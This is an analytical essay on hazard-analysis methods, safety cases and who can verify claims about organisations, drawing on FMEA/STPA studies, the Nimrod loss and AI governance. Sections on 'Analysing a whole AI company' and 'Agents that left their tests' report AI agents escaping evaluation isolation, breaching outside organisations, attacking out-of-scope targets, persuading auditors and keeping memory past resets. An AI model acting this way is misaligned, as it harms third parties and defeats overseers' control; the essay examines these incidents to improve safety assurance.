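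Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a car system that warns the driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One team member had already analysed the system with STPA. Another, who hadn't looked at those results, applied FMEA using the same documents. This stopped the second analyst from copying the first, but the study wasn't blind, because both analysts were among its authors and the one who had used STPA also made the first attempt at matching the two sets of results.

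The STPA analysis produced 22 hazards and the FMEA analysis 21. According to the paper, 13 were common to both, which leaves 9 found only with STPA and 8 only with FMEA. But the paper's list of matches pairs the 13 FMEA hazards with just 11 STPA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards each cover two from FMEA. By that count, 11 hazards came only from STPA. The totals depend on how finely each analyst describes a hazard, so a difference of one or two between the methods means very little.

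In this study, software errors made up 5 of the 8 hazards found only with FMEA, although some supporters of STPA have claimed that the older methods can't identify such errors. STPA had an advantage with hazards that arise from interactions between components, since none of the hazards found only with FMEA were of this kind. It also led to more detailed causes, such as a signal that arrives too late. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods complement each other.

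The overlap gives a rough idea of how many hazards both analysts missed. If the matched hazards are counted as STPA describes them, the FMEA analyst found 19 hazards, including 11 of the 22 on the STPA list, or half. If that analyst also found half of all the hazards that exist, the total is

19 / 0.5 = 38.

The two lists together contain 30 hazards, so about 8 would be on neither. This estimate assumes that hazards found with one method are no more likely than others to be found with the second. In practice, an obscure hazard is probably hard to find with both, in which case the true number missed would be higher. Barrett and colleagues are similarly cautious about completeness in their work on STPA and AI. They also don't claim that STPA is the best starting point, since they didn't compare it with the alternatives.

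Neither analyst found any hazard that the paper classifies as human error, which the paper attributes to the braking system involving little human input. The analysis covered sensors, controllers, brakes and engine. Within that boundary, neither method would identify a management decision such as cutting the testing budget. The study therefore compares two methods inside roughly the same boundary and can't show what a wider one would add.

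### An experiment with students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016) describes a fairer test. Researchers randomly assigned 21 students at the University of Stuttgart to three groups of seven. Each group applied three methods, each to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to find safety requirements for the software. They knew which method they were using but not what the researchers expected to find.

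| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the requirements reported | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Average share of the types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Average time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

Students using STPA reported 36% more requirements than students using FMEA and took 23% longer, so they reported about 10% more per minute. The STPA students used nearly all of the two hours, so they might have found more with extra time.

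The three figures in the first row add up to exactly 100%, so they show how the reported requirements were divided among the methods. The paper calls this "recall", which usually means the share of everything there was to find, but the figures don't account for requirements that nobody reported. The students could therefore have found most of what mattered with STPA, or very little of it.

The experiment was also small, with only nine sessions, three for each method, because each group worked together on a final list. Few of the students had any background in safety analysis, and experienced engineers might get more out of FMEA. The researchers tried out the experiment on three people from their own research group, one of whom was developing software for STPA, so that group may have had a stake in the method. Even so, this is better evidence for STPA than the comparison of braking systems,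 because the students didn't know the hypotheses.

But like the braking study, it concerned software. The students looked for requirements such as "the doors must stay closed while the train is moving", and were not asked to consider whether the railway had enough maintenance staff.

### Who ran the other comparisons

Sulaman and colleagues point out that STPA's developers took part in many of the earlier comparisons. In one, analysts using STPA identified all the causes in the fault trees used to certify an uncrewed Japanese cargo spacecraft, as well as others involving software and the way the parts fit together. In another, analysts studied a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, where radar coverage is poor, and identified 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the official documents. Leveson was an author of both studies.

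These results are encouraging, but the official analysis came first in each case. A second team may well notice something new even if it uses the same method. To find out how much STPA contributed, someone would have to give another team the same time and documents and ask it to repeat the fault trees.

Two reviews also favour STPA. Teikari, writing for the Finnish research centre VTT in 2014, reported that, in some systems, analysts using STPA had found faults that others had missed with traditional methods. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* recommends STPA over functional hazard analysis, in which the analyst asks what would happen if each function of a system went wrong.

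*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes STPA seminars and workshops that 59 staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission attended. They used STPA to find real flaws in instrument and control designs that teams using traditional methods had missed. But John Thomas, who ran the project, also co-wrote the STPA handbook, and the sessions were an introduction to the method rather than an experiment. Staff attended when their other work allowed, so those keen on STPA may have been overrepresented.

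The staff's doubts are more informative. They were concerned that the operator of a plant without diversity in its design (the use of different kinds of equipment for the same job, so that one flaw can't disable everything) might rely largely on a claim that STPA had identified every significant hazard. The staff pointed out that the quality of the analysis depends on the competence of the people doing it, and that the commission had no specific criteria for judging that competence. The same problem extends to the operator's suppliers and to whoever checks their work.

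Even a safety case for software alone depends on somebody having identified the right hazards. If a reader can't tell a competent team from an incompetent one, a long list of hazards gives little assurance, and the safety case's author needs evidence about the people who produced the list. Thomas and colleagues report that a small team with varied backgrounds can get consistent results, which suggests that the team's composition is one thing to check.

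### Google's pilot

Google first tried STPA on its own services, where the loss to prevent was an outage rather than an injury. Mylius (2025) reports the results in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, citing a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas. Two engineers worked on the analysis part-time for five months and found several defects. Finding these defects at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

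That is a good return on less than ten person-months of work, if the estimate is right. But the estimate assumes that engineers who learned of a defect beforehand would have recognised its importance and fixed it, although a long list of possible problems may contain many that never cause an outage. There was also no comparison with a second pair of engineers spending five months on the same service with a different method.

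In an article published by USENIX, an association for computer systems professionals, Google's reliability engineers say they have adopted STAMP to look for hazards and to investigate incidents. Google began its STPA training in 2021 with a class of 40 people. Employees found examples such as the crash of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft interesting, but couldn't see how they applied to software. Google then developed its own training.

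A large company's decision to adopt a method shows that its engineers find it useful, but not which part of the method helped. Google's engineers may have benefited mainly from having to draw a diagram of who controls what.

### Analysing a whole AI company

Another analysis by Mylius comes closer to testing the wider boundary. It starts from a published safety case sketch for an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company. The danger is that the agent sends confidential code to outsiders. Mylius defined the system as the whole company, including its developers, human auditors and the software that monitors the agent, and put the internet outside the boundary.

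From a much longer list, Mylius took four unsafe control actions and worked out what could cause them:

| Unsafe control action | Main cause in the scenario |
|---|---|
| The company delays shutting the agent down after it tries to send out code | Managers want the research finished, and security staff lack the authority to insist |
| An auditor approves a malicious piece of work | The agent has persuaded the auditor, and nobody checks the auditor's decisions |
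| A reset fails to clear the agent's memory | The reset function has a bug, and nothing confirms that it worked |
| The agent keeps information that it should lose between tasks | Designers assumed that it would use its file storage only for its work |

Testing the agent wouldn't reveal the first cause, which depends on whether the head of security can overrule the head of research. The second cause is partly technical. An evaluator could measure how persuasive the agent is, but would also need to know how the company chooses its auditors and whether the same auditor always reviews the same agent.

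The analysis therefore shows that an analyst who includes the company in the system can find causes there. It doesn't show how common such causes are, because Mylius chose the four examples to illustrate a range. It also doesn't show that other methods would miss them. The original safety case was a sketch that wasn't meant to be complete, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might lead to similar findings. Most people could guess without any method that commercial pressure might delay a shutdown, but STPA links that pressure to a particular decision, so the company can ask who makes the decision, how quickly and with what authority.

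Even this boundary included only losses to the AI company. Mylius listed six: its intellectual property, productivity, reputation, money, legal position and ability to operate. Mylius writes that a full analysis may consider other stakeholders. On this list, damage that an agent does to another business counts only as a lawsuit or bad publicity for the agent's developer. Ten months after Mylius's paper, the victims of two real incidents were other organisations.

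### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating its agents' cybersecurity skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation in August. The investigation reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

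The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report on the incident.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that were set up incorrectly. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one that the company used only internally. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the evaluations dated back to April and that malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

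| Where the factor lay | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | About 700 agents took part in an attack on a real company | Three models breached real organisations |
| Infrastructure | Agents that were supposed to be isolated could communicate and reach an outside company | The evaluations were misconfigured |
| Developer | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents a week after it ended | Anthropic disclosed the breaches in July, though the evaluations went back to April |

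The rows overlap somewhat. A misconfigured evaluation is a software fault, so a safety case with a technical boundary could include it if the author counted the test environment as part of the system. But people set up each new evaluation, and a claim that the environment is closed has to hold every time. An author who tested one configuration would still need evidence that somebody checks the others.

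The delay at OpenAI is harder to fit inside a technical boundary. The calculation about repeated attempts to cause a catastrophe assumed that a developer withdraws its systems as soon as it catches one attempt. The attack on Hugging Face succeeded, and Hugging Face announced it four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. In STPA terms, OpenAI had a control action, stopping the agents, but the feedback arrived too late for that action to prevent the attack. A developer could test this feedback with drills, by having an agent contact a harmless outside address and timing how long staff take to notice.

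Once they learned what had happened, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Managers made these decisions, which is some evidence that managers at both companies will interrupt valuable work after an alarm. The decisions don't show how managers would respond to an alarm that the public never hears about.

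### A model that keeps to its scope

Defenders of the technical boundary can read the same incidents differently. The misconfigured evaluation gave the models an opportunity to do damage, but a model that kept to its authorised scope would have harmed nobody, however slowly people reacted. On this view, developers should concentrate on the models, because a model that stays within its limits protects people in every organisation that uses it, including careless ones.

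This is right about what would have prevented the breaches. The difficulty is how reliable the model would need to be. Suppose a developer runs 1,200 agents and wants a 99% chance that none of them leaves its scope. If the agents behave independently, each one's probability *p* of doing so must satisfy

(1 − *p*)¹²⁰⁰ ≥ 0.99,

which means that *p* can be at most about 1 in 120,000. An agent that kept to its scope 99.9% of the time would seem very well behaved in most tests, but among 1,200 such agents the chance that at least one strays is about 70%. The agents in the attack on Hugging Face also communicated with one another, so one agent's decision could have influenced many others. Testing agents one at a time wouldn't reveal that.

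Existing tests differ on which models keep to their scope. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at leaving the surrounding security infrastructure alone. The UK's AISI then tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. In a simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The tests used different tasks and safeguards, so both results can be correct. But a developer who had seen only OpenAI's results would have expected Astra to be safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests.

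A correctly closed environment might also have prevented the breaches, even with the same models. An attack on an outside organisation requires both a model that leaves its scope and an environment it can get out of, so a developer can prevent the attack by fixing either one. The environment is easier to check, because staff can confirm before a run that the agents have no route to the internet, whereas only a very large number of tests could support a figure such as 1 in 120,000. But this defence failed in July, and a more capable agent may find a route the staff didn't know about, so a developer has good reason to want both a closed environment and a model that stays within its scope.

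Counting the factors in a table doesn't show which boundary is right, because people design, buy, configure and supervise every system, and an investigator who looks for an organisational factor will nearly always find one. It is more useful to ask whether changing that factor would have changed the outcome. As with the permit system in Tempe, nobody can rerun July 2026 with a different approach to checking evaluations, but a company can record who checked each configuration, how often the check found a mistake and how long staff took to respond to an alarm. If the checks regularly find open routes to the internet before a run begins, that is direct evidence that they prevent something.

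## Can claims about organisations and society be supported, and by whom?

A company that records how often its staff find an open route to the internet has evidence about its own working practices, but it wrote the record itself and benefits if the record looks good. Critics of wide boundaries doubt that such evidence can provide much support. Claims about culture or society are often too vague to test, and even a clear claim about an organisation may stop being true after the next reorganisation. The safety case's author may also have no power over the people the claim describes.

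### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Its safety case had declared it safe. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss, describes how that safety case was produced in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The Ministry of Defence had paid the manufacturer several hundred thousand pounds to write it. Nobody at the fleet's home base had helped write it, and very few people there knew it existed. The parties signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

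The Nimrod hazard was well inside a technical boundary, so the accident doesn't show that the boundary was too narrow. Pipes at 400 degrees ran close to fuel in a bay without fire suppression, and an engineer who examined the bay could have seen the danger. The accident does show that the quality of a technical safety case depends on the organisation that produces it, which a reader can't judge from the document alone.

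Claims about the organisation would have needed constant revision too. Warnings in 1998 called for management that was "highly attentive" to the airworthiness of an ageing fleet. Chapter 13 of the Nimrod Review describes how, over the next eight years, resources shrank while demands on the fleet grew, and nobody monitored the trend in fuel leaks. A claim that management was attentive, even if true in 1998, would have been false by the time of the fire.

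Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted them to be shorter, written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and called "Risk Cases". He agreed with the York researchers John McDermid and Tim Kelly that the author should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe. This would help with claims about organisations, because an author who lists the ways a manager could overrule an alarm has to find out what prevents each of them, instead of collecting reassuring statements about managers' commitment to safety.

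According to Haddon-Cave's statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. He had also wanted the ministry to replace its definition of a safety case as a "structured argument", but it kept the definition. People who write military air safety cases now have a manual, the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, with a chapter on pitfalls that draws on Nimrod.

### Leveson's objection

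Nancy Leveson used Nimrod as evidence against safety cases in general. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended safety cases for offshore drilling. Leveson had helped write the commission's report, but she explained her reservations about this recommendation in testimony published as the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and often ignore evidence that it isn't, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson also warned of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments about safety and spend little time making the system safer.

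Leveson, the leading advocate of analysing managers and regulators, doubts the safety case, the document that would contain the analysis. This is awkward for supporters of wide boundaries, because her STAMP model is the basis of the control-structure boundary, and Weidinger and colleagues draw on her work to argue for a wider one still. Her views are consistent, though. An analyst using STPA starts by asking how control could fail, while someone writing a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe, and a company could use STPA without ever writing a safety case.

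Confirmation bias may do more damage to claims about organisations, because authors have more freedom to choose the evidence. Suppose a company with a poor safety culture has a 30% chance of getting a favourable verdict from any one reviewer. If it commissions five independent reviews and cites only favourable ones, the chance that it has at least one to cite is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

The company can remove this problem by announcing each review before it begins and publishing every result.

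Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. But the alternatives may be no better. In a debate with Leveson on an engineers' mailing list, Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for part of an underground railway, argued that every kind of regulation is open to the bias, since developers always supply the evidence and good paperwork can describe a poor review. Leveson (2014) replied that a company required to follow a specific process can't choose what to show the regulator. In a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another engineer knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation, and saw no sign of systematic bias.

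These are engineers' impressions, and nobody in the exchange had measured the bias. Leveson's answer also requires a regulator who already knows the right process. Engineers have decades of experience with fuel pipes, but far less with checking whether an AI company's managers would act on an alarm.

### Accident rates offshore

Leveson made a stronger claim in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), a paper from the same year as her testimony. She wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". In a review of the paper, Peter Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea data didn't support her claim. Wilkinson was defending a system he had helped to build, having regulated North Sea platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster and later helped to set up Australia's offshore regulator.

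He is right that the claim lacks support, but his data don't establish the opposite. The figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory, so they can't be used to compare before and after. He also accepts that ordinary injury rates don't track the risk of an explosion, and that major disasters are too rare to provide much data.

Suppose disasters happen at random, on average once in 10 years without safety cases and once in 20 years with them. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is then about 14% (e⁻²) without safety cases and about 37% (e⁻¹) with them. So even if safety cases did halve the risk, 20 years without a disaster would be weak evidence of it. Leveson herself later called it "dicey at best" to connect countries' accident rates with their ways of regulating safety.

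The best study Wilkinson could cite was a 2003 literature review by the consultants Vectra. It found good support for the claim that safety cases had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Views were mixed on whether safety cases had improved safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, are sympathetic to safety cases but conclude that the evidence for their value is weak. They caution against assuming that safety cases have no value, since most other safety activities lack such evidence too. Such evidence is hard to gather because companies rarely publish their safety cases or share data, and few managers would pay to assure the same system twice.

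Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest comparing rival explanations of how safety cases might help. In one proposed study of aircraft software, researchers would compare a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the documents that a software standard requires. They would use interviews and observation to find out whether engineers understood the hazards better, and then count software-related safety events over five years. Habli et al. think a more rigorous argument might make little difference for wheel brakes but reduce incidents for an aircraft that taxis by itself.

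A similar study could compare boundaries by following two hospitals that introduce the same AI tool, one with a safety case for the software and the other with a safety case that includes the ward. Researchers could then see which hospital changed its staffing or procedures before an incident forced it to. With only two hospitals, they couldn't attribute a difference in deaths to the boundary, but they could learn whether the wider case changed anyone's decisions.

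### Evidence about an organisation

An author can make a claim about an organisation testable by describing an event rather than a trait such as a strong safety culture. An example is "the engineer on call can stop any agent within ten minutes without asking the research team". Observers could see this claim proved false, and several kinds of evidence could support it.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | When it goes out of date |
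|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Staff followed the procedure in the cases that auditors sampled | Whether the procedure is adequate | When the procedure or the organisation changes |
| Incident and near-miss records | What went wrong and how quickly people responded | Events that nobody noticed or reported | When the system or the workload changes |
| Staffing records | How many qualified people were on duty | Whether they were alert and had the authority to act | At the next rota or round of cuts |
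| Protected reporting | Staff can raise a concern without going through their manager | Whether they trust the protection | Possibly overnight, if someone suffers for using it |
| Unannounced drills | People respond in time to a simulated emergency | Whether they would respond if it cost the company millions | When key staff leave or the system changes |

Auditors have often checked paperwork and processes rather than actual conditions. A former railway inspector told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that audits tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. Haddon-Cave found the same weakness in military audits. Under the Ministry of Defence's *SMP12* (2007), a procedure from the year after the Nimrod loss, the independent auditor reviews the process used to produce the safety case. An auditor could do this well and still miss a physical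 hazard, such as a hot pipe next to a fuel leak.

Leveson also warns that organisations drift towards higher risk. After a quiet period, people assume the danger has fallen and give more weight to other goals. Suppose an audit finds that staff check every test environment, and that each month there is a 3% chance that the practice lapses for good. The chance that it has lapsed by the time of the next annual audit is

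1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 0.31.

With quarterly audits, it would be about 9%. Annual audits are therefore a poor match for a company that reorganises its teams every few months.

Incident records can mislead in either direction. Suppose a company has 50 near misses a year and staff report 20% of them, or 10. The company then starts protecting people who report problems and acting on what they say. A year later there are 30 near misses, but staff report 60% of them, or 18. Someone who looked only at the number of reports would think the company had become more dangerous.

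Drills give more direct evidence, but not enough to support very small probabilities. If staff respond in time in 20 out of 20 unannounced drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. If the safety case has to show a risk of one in ten million a year, most of the risk reduction has to come from something other than the staff's response.

Claims about society are usually slower to test. For example, the province is required to learn of at least 60% of the wildfires in every district, including the valley, which has 100 fires a year. If surveys of burned ground show that the province learned of 60 of the valley's fires in a year, its underlying detection rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Four years of similar data would halve that margin, but by then the province might have replaced the satellite.

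An author can support a claim about society only if somebody can measure the outcome and change its cause, and for general-purpose models, the body that can measure the outcome may not be the one that can change its cause. The province can at least count fires and decide where to put cameras, but a language model's developer can't do the equivalent for public trust in the news. A statistical agency could measure that trust, but it would struggle to separate one model's effect from everything else that happened that year.

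### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, a safety case could have relied on Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, took effect on 24 February without that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*.

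A customer who had treated the pledge as a safeguard would have lost part of its argument that day, even though the model and its test results hadn't changed. The customer had no power to stop the revision. A company can usually withdraw a public commitment, so an author should treat it as an assumption and decide in advance what to do if that happens.

Anthropic could argue that a pledge to stop while competitors carry on was always hard to keep, and that the new policy may be a more accurate guide to what it would do. Six months after dropping the pledge, the company did pause some of its riskier training following the breaches by its models, but that doesn't show that it would stop developing a model while a competitor was catching up.

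A contract would give a customer more protection than a published policy. The developer could agree to give 90 days' notice before weakening a safeguard, so the customer would have time to revise its own safety case or switch to another model. A law would be even harder for one company to change, but the customer would depend on a regulator to enforce it.

### When the regulator reviews a claim about itself

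Wilkinson proposes countering confirmation bias with a regulator who rigorously challenges the safety case. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists reliance on regulatory culture among the published criticisms of assurance cases. Leveson doubts that the US government could find enough regulators able to evaluate such arguments, or that it would pay for them.

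A control-structure boundary includes the regulator as a controller, so whoever writes the safety case has to argue that the regulator is competent. The regulator may also be the body that decides whether to accept that argument, a problem that neither Leveson nor Wilkinson raises in this exchange.

Suppose an author claims that the regulator would notice if an operator cut its night staff and would order it to stop. A reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the regulator is competent enough to do this. If a competent regulator and an incompetent one are equally likely to approve the safety case, the approval tells the reader nothing and the figure stays at 80%. If an incompetent regulator approves everything while a competent one approves 90% of such cases, the figure after approval is

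(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.78.

The approval has slightly weakened the claim about the regulator, although it may still be good evidence about the operator's equipment.

Haddon-Cave's reforms could have made this worse. He recommended that the regulator own a single Risk Case for each type of aircraft, because he had seen what happened when the ministry paid a manufacturer to write one. He also wanted regulation and audit to be more independent of the people who deliver aircraft to operations, which the Ministry of Defence (2009) called a sound recommendation. But a regulator that owned the Risk Case could not judge it independently, even if it were independent of the air force.

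Someone else therefore has to review the claims about the regulator. Britain did this for the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), the body it created after the Nimrod review. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* lists each recommendation with the minister's response, the authority's own account of its progress in 2012 and the panel's comments. A panel that has no part in running the system and publishes its findings is already a large improvement on a regulator that assesses itself, even if nobody reviews the panel.

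A company can sometimes avoid the problem by arguing that its system would stay safe even if the regulator did nothing. Regulation is then extra protection that the argument doesn't depend on. A government can't take this approach when it decides whether to allow a whole industry to operate, because its own ability to intervene is part of what it has to assess.

### Who could check from outside

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the McDermid Square, a rule of thumb that an unfamiliar problem or solution calls for more extensive evidence and more independence. With frontier AI, both the problem and the solution are unfamiliar, which is a strong reason to want outside evidence about its developers.

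Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. Audits that begin in 2028 can't support a safety case written in 2026. A registry would help readers identify an auditor, but registration wouldn't show that the auditor can judge whether a company would respond to an alarm. An author who relies on either measure should record its legal status on the date of the safety case, since legislators can amend a duty before anyone has to comply with it.

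Evaluators who work inside a company could produce evidence sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators might see which model a company really uses, who is on duty and how staff handle an alarm, all of which an annual auditor could miss. For now, though, a safety case can cite only the promises, and the companies could withdraw them, as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

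Aviation has a more developed version of this arrangement. In her testimony, Leveson describes the Designated Engineering Representatives of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), who check and can approve technical work on aircraft. Some work for the company they check, but an FAA official oversees each of them, and the agency has ways to check their qualifications and conflicts of interest. A reader judging an embedded AI evaluator would want to know who pays the evaluator, who can dismiss them, and whether they can report a problem without the company's permission.

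On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* and Forbes's *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs*. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a signature shows only what a company says it intends to do. The external auditors could eventually provide real evidence if they get enough access and publish what they find.

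Industry bodies can also put pressure on their members. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, American nuclear companies created INPO, an organisation that reviews safety at their plants. Leveson points out that companies have an extra incentive to do well in these reviews because the reviews are linked to the plants' insurance. The White House accord would be more useful to someone writing a safety case if a bad audit had similar financial consequences.

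### Hazards that no owner accepts

No single organisation can provide all this evidence, so the natural compromise is a set of linked safety cases. Each owner argues for what it controls and relies on the others for the rest, as with a component safety case or the modules of the BIG argument. This deals with the complaint that anyone who writes a wide safety case has to answer for people they have no power over. It is less clear how well this approach works in practice, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the wider adoption of modular safety cases an open question.

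Chambers's account of his own work on the underground railway shows how the links can succeed. The rail authority allocated some of its hazards to his team and documented how much risk it would tolerate. At the end of the three-year project, he verified that every entry in the hazard log had evidence of corrective action. On Taiwan's high-speed railway, by contrast, his company was five companies down the chain from the authority. If each of five handovers has a 95% chance of passing on a hazard correctly, the chance that the hazard gets through all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

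Involving several organisations doesn't guarantee that any of them will take responsibility. According to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The fatal risk was still unresolved when the three organisations finished.

Some hazards are not clearly any one organisation's responsibility. If three employers use the same hiring model and it rejects the same qualified people for all of them, each employer can defend its own error rate, and the supplier can say that the employers make the decisions. All four safety cases may be accurate, yet nobody has argued that it is acceptable for those applicants to be shut out by all three employers.

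Someone therefore has to be responsible for the list of hazards for the whole arrangement, and for any hazard that nobody else accepts. In British defence work, a Duty Holder can take that role. In a hospital or factory, the organisation that decides to switch the system on is a sensible choice. If the model's supplier and the software company both refuse responsibility for a hazard, the hospital can control the hazard itself, restrict the use of the system or decide not to use it.

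The three employers don't decide jointly to switch the model on, so this rule doesn't help them. The supplier is the best candidate, because it can change the model for all of them. If it refuses, only a government can impose the duty. Until then, the hazard should stay open in the records, and each author should state it as an exception to the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe.

An open entry protects people only if someone can refuse to approve the system because of it. The parties signed off the Nimrod's safety case with its open risks on record, and the aircraft kept flying.
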